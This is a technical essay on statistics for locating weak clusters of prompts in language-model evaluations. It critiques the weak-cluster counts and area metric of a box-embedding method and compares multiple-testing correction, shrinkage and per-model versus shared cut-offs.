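According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), correcting for 40 comparisons in this way requires about 2.1 times as many questions to detect the same difference. Such a strict correction makes sense when even one false positive would be serious. A developer looking for places to improve a model can usually tolerate a few false leads, as long as most of the weaknesses on the list are real.

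The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed for that case. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all the flags. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(i) ≤ (i / m) · q

where p(i) is the i-th smallest p-value and q is the share of false flags the researcher will accept. That p-value and all smaller ones count as significant.

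For example, suppose ten clusters have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and q is 0.05. Without correction, six clusters would count as weak. The fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its limit of 0.020, but the fifth is above its limit of 0.025, and all the later ones are also above their limits. The procedure therefore flags four clusters, while Bonferroni would flag two.

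The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a kind of positive dependence, where a low p-value on one test makes low p-values on the others more likely. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) argues that tests that share questions plausibly have this dependence. It applied the procedure to 166 tests of its training methods, and 77 remained significant. Nested clusters also share questions, so the same argument should apply to a cluster tree. The paper notes that the procedure limits the expected share of false results but doesn't identify which results are false.

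A researcher can also reduce the number of tests by requiring at least 20 questions in a node. This would limit the 4,000-question MATH tree to 200 separate nodes at any one level of detail, instead of 800. It removes many tests that had little chance of finding a weakness, but it also misses narrow weaknesses.

### Pulling small averages toward the overall mean

Correcting for multiple tests changes which clusters to report but not their average scores, which are likely to exaggerate the weakness. For example, at τ = 0.5, a node of five questions can count as weak only if the model scores 0% on it. Every five-question node reported as weak therefore shows a score of 0%, even if the model's true accuracy there is 30%.

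Shrinkage addresses this by pulling each cluster's average toward the overall mean, and it pulls small clusters more than large ones. A simple version, which *DIAG* (2026) uses to estimate success rates for mathematical topics, is

(C + κ · p̄) / (N + κ)

Here C is the number of successes, N the number of questions, p̄ the overall success rate and κ the strength of the pull. The formula has the same effect as adding κ imaginary questions on which the model succeeds at its overall rate.

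Suppose the overall accuracy is 70% and κ is 20. The estimate for a cluster with 0 of 5 answers correct rises from 0% to (0 + 14) / 25 = 56%. The estimate for a cluster with 20 of 50 answers correct rises from 40% to (20 + 14) / 70 = 49%. The larger cluster now has the lower estimate, although its raw accuracy was much higher.

At τ = 0.5, EvalTree's test would count the smaller cluster as weak (0 of 5 correct, p = 0.031) but not the larger one (20 of 50 correct, p = 0.10). Under the assumptions behind the shrinkage formula, however, the chance that the true accuracy is below 50% is about 27% for the smaller cluster and 60% for the larger one. The two methods disagree because the test looks at each cluster alone, while shrinkage also uses the fact that most clusters are near 70%.

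The result depends on κ. Setting κ to 20 with a mean of 70% assumes that true accuracies vary between clusters with a standard deviation of ten points. If they vary more, κ should be smaller. Researchers can estimate this variation from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) used it in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* to estimate a language model's accuracy on individual topics. They combined each topic's average with a prediction based on the other topics, giving the average more weight in large topics. The estimates had substantially lower error than the raw averages, and the intervals were narrower while still containing the true value about as often as intended. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a related approach from survey statistics, where researchers have long had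 to estimate figures for many small areas from few responses in each.

Shrinkage can also hide a real weakness. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated drug trials in which the drug worked for most patients but not for one subgroup. For that subgroup, the raw estimates were right on average, while shrinkage made the drug look somewhat effective. Even so, one family of shrinkage methods correctly ranked the subgroup as the worst in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for the raw estimates. The raw estimates also made whichever subgroup came out worst look considerably worse than it was, and shrinkage removed most of that error.

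A cluster tree might reduce this problem by providing a better target than the overall mean. The estimate for a small trigonometry cluster could move toward the geometry average, which should usually be closer to the truth than the average for all of mathematics. If the model is bad at geometry, the trigonometry estimate would then stay low.

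## Counting weak clusters at every size threshold

Instead of choosing a single size threshold, Bhuiya and colleagues count the weak clusters at every one. For one model's tree, the weak-cluster count at threshold t is

W(t) = number of clusters w with S(w) ≤ R and |w| ≥ t

Here S(w) is the average score of the prompts in cluster w, |w| is the number of prompts in it, and R is the score cut-off, which comes from the 25th percentile of the scores. R stays the same as t changes.

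A tree of 500 prompts has 499 clusters of two or more prompts. Bhuiya and colleagues divide the number of weak clusters with at least t prompts by 499 and plot this percentage against t, which gives the cumulative curve. At t = 2, the curve shows the share of all clusters that are weak. It never rises as t increases, because a cluster with at least ten prompts also has at least nine. If the curve drops to zero quickly, all the weak clusters are small. If it is above zero at t = 40, at least one weak cluster has 40 or more prompts.

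To compare two trees with a single number, Bhuiya and colleagues add up the counts for every t above 1:

area = W(2) + W(3) + W(4) + …

They call this the area under the curve. The area under the curve they plot is actually 499 times smaller, but this doesn't affect comparisons between two trees of the same size.

### What the area adds up

The paper doesn't break this sum down, but it has a simple meaning. A weak cluster of five prompts is included in the count at thresholds of 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it adds four to the area. In general, each weak cluster adds its size minus one:

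area = Σ (|w| − 1), summed over the weak clusters

A weak pair therefore adds 1 to the area, and a weak cluster of 100 prompts adds 99. If the average score of a 100-prompt cluster falls from just above the cut-off to just below it, the area grows as much as if 99 new weak pairs had appeared.

The clusters in a tree are also nested. A low-scoring prompt may belong to a weak pair inside a weak group of four inside a weak group of eight, and the area counts the prompt in all three.

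In an invented example, eight prompts all score at or below the cut-off and form one branch of a tree. The other prompts score so high that no cluster containing any of them is weak. Whatever the branch's shape, joining the eight takes seven merges, and each merge creates a weak cluster, so the count is 7.

The area depends on the order of the merges. The table shows the number of weak clusters at each threshold for a balanced tree, in which groups of equal size merge, and for a chain, in which prompts join one at a time:

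| Tree | t = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Chain | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 28 |

The prompts and their scores are the same in both trees, but the chain has 65% more area.

Biologists measure this difference in the shape of evolutionary trees with the Sackin index, which is the total size of all the clusters in a tree. For eight prompts, the index is lowest for a balanced tree, at 24, and highest for a chain, at 35. Subtracting one for each of the seven clusters gives the areas of 17 and 28. *Revealing the building blocks of tree balance* (Knüver and Fischer, 2025) breaks the index down into simpler parts.

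The gap widens quickly as the group grows. A balanced tree of n prompts, where n is a power of two, has a Sackin index of n · log₂ n, while a chain has n(n + 1)/2 − 1. With 64 low-scoring prompts instead of eight, the area would be 321 for a balanced tree and 2,016 for a chain, although both would have 63 weak clusters.

This could affect the comparison between boxes and vectors. Vectors are merged with Ward linkage, which favors fairly even merges, while the rule for boxes has no term that does so. If the box rule produces more chain-like trees, boxes would get a larger area even where both methods group the same low-scoring prompts. The paper doesn't report the shapes of its trees, but the Sackin index of each tree would show whether this is a problem.

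### Counting each weak area once

EvalTree and TIDE avoid counting nested clusters repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues report the broadest cluster on each branch that meets their conditions, while Chen and colleagues keep going down as long as a smaller weak cluster lies below and report only the most specific one. Leaving aside their size thresholds and statistical tests, the eight-prompt example gives these results:

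| Rule | Balanced | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Every weak cluster (*Prompt2Box* count) | 7 | 7 |
| *Prompt2Box* area | 17 | 28 |
| Broadest weak cluster on each branch (EvalTree) | 1 | 1 |
| Most specific weak cluster on each branch (TIDE) | 4 | 1 |

If the eight prompts share one underlying weakness, EvalTree's rule gives the most natural answer. TIDE's rule also depends on the shape of the tree. It returns four pairs in the balanced tree but only the first pair in the chain, leaving out the other six prompts.

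Another option is to count, for each threshold t, how many prompts belong to at least one weak cluster of size t or more. In the example, both trees have eight such prompts at every threshold from 2 to 8. This count would still show whether the low-scoring prompts form large groups, but unlike a count of clusters, it wouldn't increase just because a tree nests many clusters inside one another.

### Boxes against vectors

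Bhuiya and colleagues built a box tree and a vector tree for each of 17 models, using the same 500 prompts for both trees of a given model. On average, the box trees had 7.7% more weak clusters and 13.5% more area. The figures for individual models vary widely:

| Change from vectors to boxes | Weak clusters | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +7.7% | +13.5% |
| Median | +7.3% | +8.0% |
| Models with an increase | 12 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
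| Largest increase | +42.9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | +63.4% (Llama 2 70B) |
| Largest decrease | −9.3% (WizardLM 70B) | −29.7% (StarChat) |

About three quarters of the average gain in area comes from three of the 17 models. The area rose by 63.4% for Llama 2 70B, 55.1% for Alpaca 7B and 50.8% for GPT-4. The average gain for the other 14 models was only 4.3%.

Averaging percentages also favors boxes slightly. If the area rises from 100 to 150 for one model and falls from 150 to 100 for another, the changes of +50% and −33% average to a gain of about 8%, although neither method is ahead overall. In a geometric mean, these two changes cancel out. Using it lowers the average gain in area from 13.5% to 11.0%.

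The direction of the result is better supported than its size. If neither method had an advantage and the models were independent, one method or the other would lead on at least 13 of the 17 models about 5% of the time. But several of the models are versions of Llama that other groups trained further, and the same two encoders produced all the trees. The models are therefore not independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if they were.

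Some of the large percentages also come from small numbers. For GPT-4, the published percentages are consistent with an increase from 35 to 39 in weak clusters and from 63 to 95 in area. Four extra weak clusters of nine prompts each could produce that whole increase in area.

Across all the models, the smallest whole-number counts that fit the published percentages average about 95 weak clusters per tree for vectors and 99 for boxes. If these are the true counts, boxes produce about 4.9% more weak clusters in total than vectors. The published average increase is higher because it weights every model equally, and a small change is a large percentage for models with few weak clusters.

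Which method is better sometimes depends on whether they are compared by count or by area. For Llama 2 7B, boxes found 13.0% more weak clusters but had 9.5% less area, so their weak clusters must have been smaller on average. For Bard, boxes found 1.1% fewer weak clusters but had 6.6% more area.

### Whether more weak clusters mean better clustering

In simple cases, a higher count does indicate better clustering, as Bhuiya and colleagues assume. Suppose again that eight prompts score low and that a cluster is weak only if all of its prompts are among those eight. The count then depends on how well the tree keeps them together:

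| How the tree arranges the eight prompts | Weak clusters | Separate weak areas |
|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 7 | 1 |
| Two groups of four | 6 | 2 |
| Four pairs | 4 | 4 |
| All apart | 0 | 0 |

In general, n low-scoring prompts in k separate groups produce n − k weak clusters. The count is therefore highest when all the low-scoring prompts are in one group, which supports using the count to judge a clustering method.

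But this means the count is not the number of weaknesses. In the table, the tree with the most weak clusters has only one weak area, while the tree with four weak areas has a count of 4. The paper's abstract describes the 13.5% increase in area as identifying 13.5% more weaknesses, but better grouping could produce that increase while reducing the number of separate weak areas a developer has to look into.

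Mixing unrelated prompts can also raise the count. Suppose the cut-off is 6 and four prompts score 1, 1, 10 and 10. A good method pairs the two low scores and the two high scores. It finds two weak clusters, the low pair and the group of all four, which averages 5.5. A poor method pairs each low score with a high one. It finds three weak clusters, because both pairs and the group of four average 5.5. The poor method also has the larger area, 5 compared with 4.

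This happens because the low scores are so far below the cut-off that pairing a low-scoring prompt with a high-scoring one still gives an average below it. If the low prompts had scored 5 instead of 1, the mixed pairs would have averaged 7.5 and only the low pair would have been weak. Whether mixing hides weak clusters or creates them therefore depends on how the model's scores are spread around the cut-off.

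The paper's results give the assumption some support. For 13 of the 17 models, neighboring prompts (those with the same immediate parent) had more similar scores in the box tree than in the vector tree. The area rose by an average of 18.8% for those models and fell by an average of 3.8% for the other four. Across all 17 models, the improvement in similarity has a rank correlation of 0.44 with the change in area and 0.36 with the change in the number of weak clusters. The correlations are modest and the sample is small, but the direction is what one would expect if the count reflects good grouping.

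The comparison between versions of the box encoder points the other way:

| Version | Neighbors' scores closer than random by | Weak clusters, compared with vectors | Area, compared with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 9.3% | – | – |
| Box | 12.9% | +7.7% | +13.5% |
| Box, no linking set | 13.2% | +2.9% | +7.8% |
| Box, no synthetic data | 10.3% | +5.9% | +11.0% |

The version without the linking set has the most similar neighbors and was best at predicting a prompt's score from the scores of nearby prompts. Yet it has the smallest gains in weak clusters and area of the three box versions. The version without synthetic data has the least similar neighbors of the three but the second-largest gains in both. These differences may be noise, given how much the results vary between models. But if counting weak clusters can't reliably rank these versions, a gain of 7.7% is limited evidence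 that one clustering is better than another.

### What shuffled scores would produce

Any tree will contain some weak clusters by chance, even if its grouping of prompts has nothing to do with the model's abilities. To find out how many, a researcher can keep the tree fixed, shuffle the scores among the prompts and count the weak clusters again. Repeating this many times gives the range of counts to expect by chance.

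This is an established way to test trees. *A general strategy to determine the congruence* looks for clusters in a tree that contain an unusual number of items from a given class, and compares the result with those from randomly shuffled class labels while keeping the tree's shape fixed. Bhuiya and colleagues report a random baseline for the similarity of neighbors' scores and for the link between depth and specificity, but not for the number of weak clusters or the area.

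An invented example shows how large the chance count could be. Suppose that 10% of prompts score 2, 15% score 5 and 75% score 8, and that the cut-off is 5. A random pair is weak if both prompts score 5 or less, or if one scores 2 and the other 8. The chance of this is

0.25² + 2 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.2125

About 21% of random pairs would therefore count as weak, compared with 10.6% of random groups of three, 7.4% of groups of four and 1.3% of groups of eight.

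The total depends on how many small clusters the tree has. *Probabilities on cladograms* gives the expected number of pairs in a family of random trees with m leaves (here, prompts):

m · (1 − α) / (3 − 2α)

A pair here means two leaves that merge directly with each other. The parameter α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the formula gives m/3 pairs, as in the Yule model of how species branch. At α = 1, the tree is a chain, which always has exactly one pair. The next table applies the 21% chance to trees of 500 prompts:

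| Tree | Pairs | Weak pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts merge in pairs first | 250 | 53 |
| Random tree, α = 0 | 167 | 35 |
| Random tree, α = 0.5 | 125 | 27 |
| Chain | 1 | 0.2 |

These numbers depend on the invented scores, so they don't show how many of the paper's weak clusters are due to chance, but the share could be large. In the real trees, neighboring prompts' scores were only 9% to 13% closer together than those of random prompts, so for many pairs you can't tell much from the tree about whether both scores will be low. If the real scores were shuffled, a substantial part of the count would probably remain.

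Chance could also affect the comparison between boxes and vectors. Both trees have 499 clusters, so a tree with 30 more pairs has 30 fewer clusters of three or more. If the missing clusters were large ones, which are almost never weak by chance, the extra pairs would add about six weak clusters under the invented scores. The average difference between the box and vector trees is probably less than five. The bias could favor either method. If the box trees are more like chains, they have fewer pairs, and the count understates their advantage even though the area may overstate it.

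The right-hand side of the cumulative curve is less vulnerable to this problem. Random scores often produce weak pairs but would almost never produce a weak cluster of 30 prompts, at least in this example. A gap between two methods at a threshold of 30 is therefore harder to explain by chance than the same gap at a threshold of two. But few clusters are that large, so one or two of them may account for the whole gap.

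A shuffled baseline for *Prompt2Box* would take very little computation because its trees are built from the prompt text alone and would not need rebuilding after each shuffle, whereas those in *FailureScope* would. A researcher could shuffle each model's scores 1,000 times and recount the weak clusters in both trees each time. Subtracting each tree's average shuffled count from its real count would show how many more weak clusters it has than expected from its shape and the spread of scores.

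Shuffling can also help with individual clusters. Researchers who monitor drug safety face a similar problem when they search a tree of medical outcomes for side effects, because broad categories include the cases in narrower ones. *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) describes a method that calculates a test statistic for every node and compares the largest one with the largest from each simulated dataset in which the drug has no effect. The simulated trees have the same overlaps as the real one, so the comparison accounts for them.

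After each shuffle, a researcher could calculate a p-value for every cluster in the tree and record the smallest. A cluster would be flagged only if its p-value in the real data was lower than the recorded minimum in at least 95% of the shuffles. This would limit the chance of any false alarm in a tree with no real pattern to about 5%, without treating nested clusters as independent tests.

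## Why raw counts mislead across model sizes and families

In the appendix of *Prompt2Box*, Bhuiya and colleagues plot a cumulative curve for each of 17 models, but the lowest curve does not necessarily belong to the model with the fewest weaknesses. Each model has its own panel, and the panels are arranged in three groups. The first has GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bard, Falcon 40B, StarChat and Alpaca 7B. The second has three sizes of Llama 2, two of UltraLM and Vicuna 33B, all from the Llama family. The third has three sizes of WizardLM, Pythia 12B and MPT 30B. The groups match model families only roughly, because Alpaca and WizardLM also started from Llama.

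Although every panel has the same axes, each curve comes from a different set of 500 prompts, arranged in a different tree. The models also date from around 2023, so their counts help explain the method but aren't evidence of what current models can do.

### Who answered the prompts and who graded them

The prompts and scores come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Each model answered about 15,000 prompts on average, but the split was uneven, and Pythia 12B had fewer than 5,000 usable samples.

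Because only four models answered each prompt, two models' trees have few prompts in common. If the four were chosen at random, any other model answered about 3/16 of a given model's prompts. If each tree uses a random 500 of its model's 15,000 prompts, two trees share about three prompts on average. If each tree instead uses the first 500 prompts its model answered, two trees share about 94, so more than four fifths of their prompts still differ.

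The grades do reflect answer quality to some extent. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people will prefer) trained only on this dataset. It agreed with human preferences 66.8% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing, and beat open-source alternatives by more than six points. But those benchmarks compare two answers to the same prompt, so the result is little evidence that a 6 for a poem means about the same as a 6 for a computer program. Grades should be comparable in this way because finding weak clusters requires comparing scores on different prompts.

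The dataset has grades from 1 to 5 for separate qualities, such as honesty, and an overall score from 1 to 10. The prediction errors that Bhuiya and colleagues report suggest they used the overall score. Predicting a score from the average score on five random prompts gives an error of √1.2, or about 1.1, times the standard deviation of the scores. For Falcon 40B the error is 2.42, which implies a standard deviation of 2.2, but scores between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2.

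This matters because some of the overall scores were wrong. In late 2023 the data company Argilla found hundreds of answers with very negative written critiques and an overall score of 10, the maximum. The dataset's creators later corrected the scores. If a tree used the uncorrected scores, some of the worst answers would raise their cluster's average. For example, four answers that each deserve a 1 would average 5.5 if two of them had a 10. Weak models probably have more of these errors because they give more very bad answers, so the errors could hide some of their weak clusters.

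GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models it judged. If it favored its own style of answer, its scores would be too high compared with those of the other 16.

### Recovering the counts from percentages

Bhuiya and colleagues publish the percentage change in the number of weak clusters from vectors to boxes, but not the counts themselves. Because the counts must be whole numbers, only some pairs of counts fit the published percentage.

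For Llama 2 7B, the three versions of the box encoder gave 24.64%, 13.04% and 11.59% more weak clusters than the vector tree. If the vector tree had 69 weak clusters, these increases would be

- 0.2464 × 69 = 17.00
- 0.1304 × 69 = 9.00
- 0.1159 × 69 = 8.00

The smallest vector count that turns all three percentages into whole clusters is 69, which would give counts of 86, 78 and 77 for the three box versions. A random percentage with two decimals would fit 69 only about once in 145 tries, so all three are very unlikely to fit by accident.

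The same calculation gives these smallest possible counts for other models:

| Model | Vector | Box | Box, no synthetic data | Box, no linking set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 78 | 86 | 77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 92 | 98 | 95 | 96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75 | 95 | 100 | 91 |
| WizardLM 7B | 118 | 128 | 131 | 119 |
| WizardLM 13B | 74 | 83 | 77 | 83 |
| WizardLM 70B | 151 | 137 | 138 | 139 |
| UltraLM 13B | 126 | 138 | 140 | 137 |
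| UltraLM 65B | 131 | 133 | 130 | 126 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 40 | 31 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 39 | 40 | 36 |

These counts are inferences, and multiples of them also fit. Llama 2 7B could have 138 weak clusters in its vector tree instead of 69. Multiples are implausible for some models, such as WizardLM 70B, where doubling the count would make 61% of all clusters weak. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's vector-tree count could believably be 56 or 84 instead of 28. The left end of each published curve can show which count is right, because its height is the count divided by 499. GPT-3.5 Turbo's curve would start at 5.6% for a count of 28 and at 11.2% for a count of 56.

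If the smallest counts are right, the number of weak clusters doesn't fall steadily as models get larger. In the vector trees, Llama 2 13B has more weak clusters than either the 7B or the 70B model, and GPT-4 has more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. WizardLM 70B has twice as many weak clusters as WizardLM 13B, but it is unlikely to have twice as many weaknesses.

The ranking of the models also depends on the encoder. With the box encoder trained without synthetic data, the Llama 2 counts rise with size, from 86 to 95 to 100. With the full box encoder, GPT-3.5 Turbo has one more weak cluster than GPT-4 instead of seven fewer, and UltraLM 13B overtakes UltraLM 65B. Each model's prompts and scores are the same for every encoder, so a ranking that changes with the encoder is weak evidence about the models.

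### A cut-off that moves with the model

The score cut-off comes from the 25th percentile, but the paper's definition doesn't specify whether this is the percentile of each model's own scores or of all 17 models' scores together. Anyone comparing the curves should check this in the code Bhuiya and colleagues released.

WizardLM 70B has more weak clusters than WizardLM 7B in all four columns, even though it generally gives better answers. This suggests that the percentile cut-off is set separately for each model, because with a shared cut-off the 70B model should have fewer weak clusters. Differences between the prompts could also cause this, so the evidence is not conclusive.

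If the percentile is each model's own, better answers need not lower the count. Suppose a larger model scores exactly two points higher than a smaller one on every prompt, and both models have the same tree. The larger model's 25th percentile is then two points higher too, and so is its cut-off. Here are four clusters from such a tree:

| Cluster | Smaller model's average | Larger model's average |
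|---|---|---|
| Non-English requests | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Network programming | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Legal summaries | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Recipes | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| **Weak clusters, own cut-offs of 5 and 7** | **3** | **3** |
| **Weak clusters, common cut-off of 5** | **3** | **1** |

With its own cut-off, each model has three weak clusters, although the larger one is much better at everything.

The count can even rise as a model improves. Suppose a smaller model has 100 low-scoring prompts scattered over 60 small groups in its tree. If a cluster is weak only when all its prompts score low, the tree has 100 − 60 = 40 weak clusters. A larger model fixes most of the scattered failures but still does badly on non-English requests. Its lowest 100 scores are higher than the smaller model's, but they fall in only 10 groups, so it has 100 − 10 = 90 weak clusters. The higher count correctly reflects that the larger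 model's relatively poor answers are more concentrated, but it doesn't mean the model got worse.

### One point on a ten-point scale

Rounding the cut-off to a whole number also distorts comparisons. Because many answers get the same score, a tiny difference between two models can move the cut-off past a large group of prompts.

Suppose models X and Y have these scores on 500 prompts each:

| | X | Y |
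|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring 5 or less | 40 | 40 |
| Prompts scoring 6 | 80 | 90 |
| Prompts scoring 7 | 100 | 90 |
| Prompts scoring 8 or more | 280 | 280 |
| 25th percentile | 7 | 6 |
| Prompts at or below the percentile | 220 | 130 |
| Prompts strictly below the percentile | 120 | 40 |

Y is slightly worse, because ten of its answers got a 6 instead of a 7. This lowers its 25th percentile from 7 to 6. The worse model therefore has far fewer low-scoring prompts from which weak clusters can form, whether or not scores equal to the percentile count as low.

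Rounding matters most for models whose scores lie close together. The random-prediction errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.07 for GPT-4 and 2.10 for Pythia 12B. If scores followed a bell curve, lowering the cut-off by a full point from each model's 25th percentile would leave about 5% of GPT-4's scores below it, compared with 13% of Pythia's. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the same rounding would still affect GPT-4 more.

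This might help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 have the lowest counts of the 17, since their scores also have the narrowest spread. But Bard's spread is nearly as narrow, and its smallest possible vector count is 91. The difference could depend on where each model's percentile falls relative to a whole number. Reporting each model's cut-off and the number of prompts that meet it would make this easy to check.

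### Different prompts and different trees

Even if two models were equally good at everything, their counts of weak clusters would differ because they were tested on different prompts. Suppose 10% of the prompts available for each model are in languages other than English, and both models score low on all of them. A random sample of 500 will contain about 50 such prompts, with a standard deviation of 6.7, so one model could easily get 43 and the other 57. If each model's non-English prompts form a single branch of its tree, those branches will contain 42 and 56 weak clusters.

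That gap of 14 comes entirely from the choice of prompts. In the vector trees, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B differ by only six.

Most of the models answered many thousands of prompts, so researchers could measure this variation by repeatedly drawing samples of 500, building a tree from each and counting its weak clusters. The range of counts for one model would indicate how large a gap between two models has to be to reflect more than sampling variation. Bhuiya and colleagues report one tree for each model and method, so a reader can't tell how much the counts would vary from sample to sample.

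The tree adds another source of variation, because the position of a prompt depends on which other prompts are in the sample. Suppose two models each have 40 low-scoring prompts in Spanish. In the first tree, these merge with each other before anything else. In the second, the sample contains many English prompts on the same subjects, so the Spanish prompts split into eight groups of five, and each group merges with high-scoring English prompts on its subject. The counts are:

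| | One group of 40 | Eight groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak clusters of 2 or more prompts | 39 | 32 |
| Weak clusters of 10 or more prompts | 7 to 31 | 0 |

The figure is 7 for a balanced tree and 31 for a chain. At a size threshold of 10, the second model appears to have no weakness, although both models do equally badly in Spanish.

Switching the clustering tree from vectors to boxes raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's count of weak clusters by 42.9%, even though its prompts and scores stayed the same. A similar gap between two models with different trees could therefore have nothing to do with their abilities.

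### One cut-off for every model

Using the same cut-off for all models would keep the standard from moving. The count would then tend to fall as models improve, but mostly because their overall scores rise.

Suppose the cut-off is 5 and two models' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5. The weaker model averages 6 and the stronger one 8. If 500 prompts are paired at random, regardless of topic or difficulty, the pair averages have a standard deviation of 1.5/√2 = 1.06. About 17% of the weaker model's pairs will average 5 or less, compared with 0.2% of the stronger model's. With 250 pairs, the weaker model will have about 43 weak clusters and the stronger model fewer than one.

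These clusters don't show which kinds of prompts the models get wrong. The difference in counts only reflects the difference in average scores, which a researcher can calculate without clustering.

The problem is worse for a model whose overall average is below the cut-off. If it averages 4.5, about 68% of random pairs and about 93% of random groups of 20 count as weak. The cluster that contains the whole benchmark also counts as weak. Nearly every large cluster is then on the list, so the count can't help a developer choose among them.

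A common cut-off also makes the result depend more on how the judge treats each model. If GPT-4 gave its own answers an extra point, a cut-off set at a percentile of its own scores would also rise by a point, and its count of weak clusters would stay the same. Under a common cut-off, the extra point would lower that count and make GPT-4 look better than it is.

Researchers could set a common cut-off at the 25th percentile of all the models' pooled scores. This avoids choosing a number by hand, but the cut-off then depends on which models are in the study. Removing the weakest models could raise it from 5 to 7, and more of GPT-4's clusters would then count as weak even though its answers hadn't changed.

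The right choice depends on what someone wants to know:

| Cut-off | Question it helps answer | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own percentile | Are this model's relatively poor answers concentrated in certain kinds of prompt? | A developer deciding what to improve next |
| A fixed score for all models | On which kinds of prompt does each model fall short of a required standard? | A company choosing a model for a particular job |
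| A percentile of all models' scores | On which kinds of prompt does a model do badly by the standards of this group? | A researcher surveying a set of models |

For the company, a list of the weak clusters is more useful than a count of them. A model with 30 weak clusters about poetry might be a better choice for legal work than one with five weak clusters about contracts. Under any of these cut-offs, a fair comparison of counts also requires the same prompts and the same tree.

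### Two sizes of Llama 2 on a map

Bhuiya and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B using a map, without counting clusters, and the 70B model did better across much of it.

However, if the smallest possible counts are right, the larger model has more weak clusters, with 95 in its box tree compared with 78 for the smaller one. This is compatible with the map, which reflects how good the answers are, if each count uses the model's own percentile. The count then reflects how that model's relatively poor answers are grouped.

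To draw the map, the researchers have to reduce boxes with 768 dimensions to two. Their method, Box-SNE, first looks at how much each box overlaps the others. If a box has overlaps of 6, 3 and 1 with three other boxes, it converts these into shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It then calculates the same shares, q, for the boxes on the map and adjusts the map to reduce the mismatch

Σ p · log(p / q)

where p stands for the original shares. The mismatch is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. Box-SNE applies this formula both to the overlaps and to the entailment scores, which measure how far one box lies inside another. Overlap gets a weight of 0.8 and entailment 0.2, because the researchers found that the boxes otherwise ended up in poor positions.

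The map loses some information. The rank correlation between the original box volumes and the areas on the map is 0.73, so the order of sizes is mostly right but has many exceptions. The correlation is 0.88 for overlaps and 0.85 for entailment. Box-SNE also makes every box on the map a square, because boxes with freely chosen sides tended to collapse into thin strips. The squares crowd together, a problem that Bhuiya and colleagues list as unsolved.

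Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on English text, so a larger model of the same family would not necessarily do better in the multilingual region, where both sizes score low. The researchers kept only English examples from two of the main sources they used to train the box encoder, so the encoder may place prompts in other languages together because they look unfamiliar, whatever they ask for. That would still help a developer notice a language problem, but it could hide differences between tasks, such as translation and programming requests in Spanish.

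Llama 2 7B also scored low in some of the small boxes where the 70B model did. The map labels two prompts to illustrate the sizes: a request for a C program that handles the client side of a network connection and detects transmission errors, and a much shorter request to list ways of automating something. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that making a model larger does not remove all its failures on very specific prompts.

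That conclusion is plausible, but each of these boxes rests on a single graded answer and may look smaller on the map than it is in the original space. If both models fail the same prompt, bad luck is a less likely explanation, although an unclear prompt or a consistent grading error could affect both. Having each model answer the prompt several times, along with a few variations with the same constraints, would show whether the failure persists.

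## Comparing models on one shared set of clusters

When two models have separate trees, their weak-cluster counts also reflect differences in prompts, cut-offs and tree shapes. A fairer comparison holds all of these constant, so that only the models' answers differ:

1. Give every model the same questions, with the same instructions and the same grader.
2. Build one cluster tree, without using the scores of the models under comparison.
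3. Choose clusters that don't overlap, and calculate every model's score in each of them.
4. Compare the models question by question within each cluster, allowing for the number of clusters tested.

A tree built from the text alone, like EvalTree's, meets the second condition automatically. A tree built around one model's failures would fit that model's weaknesses better than other models', so it could make that model look worse.

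The third step matters because a method may report weaknesses at different levels for different models. If it reports algebra for one model and polynomials for the other, a researcher needs both models' scores on both nodes. The second model may be just as bad at the rest of algebra but have narrowly missed the significance threshold there.

### Testing differences question by question

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree show which one is better. In a cluster of n questions, let x be the number that only model X gets right and y the number that only model Y gets right. The accuracy gap is then

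gap = (x − y) / n

If the models are equally good at this kind of question, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the chance that x + y fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. This is the exact McNemar test.

Suppose X gets 40 of 50 questions right and Y gets 32, a gap of 16 points. If X alone is right on 10 questions and Y alone on 2, the p-value is 0.04. If those counts are 18 and 10, the accuracies are the same but the p-value is 0.19. A researcher therefore needs the results for each question to judge how strong the evidence is.

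Here is an invented comparison on one tree with six clusters of 100 questions, where a cluster is weak if the model scores 60% or less:

| Cluster | X | Y | Only X right | Only Y right | p-value | Weak for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometry | 45% | 48% | 8 | 11 | 0.65 | Both |
| Contract law | 52% | 81% | 4 | 33 | < 0.001 | X |
| Unit conversion | 84% | 50% | 38 | 4 | < 0.001 | Y |
| Probability | 58% | 62% | 11 | 15 | 0.56 | X |
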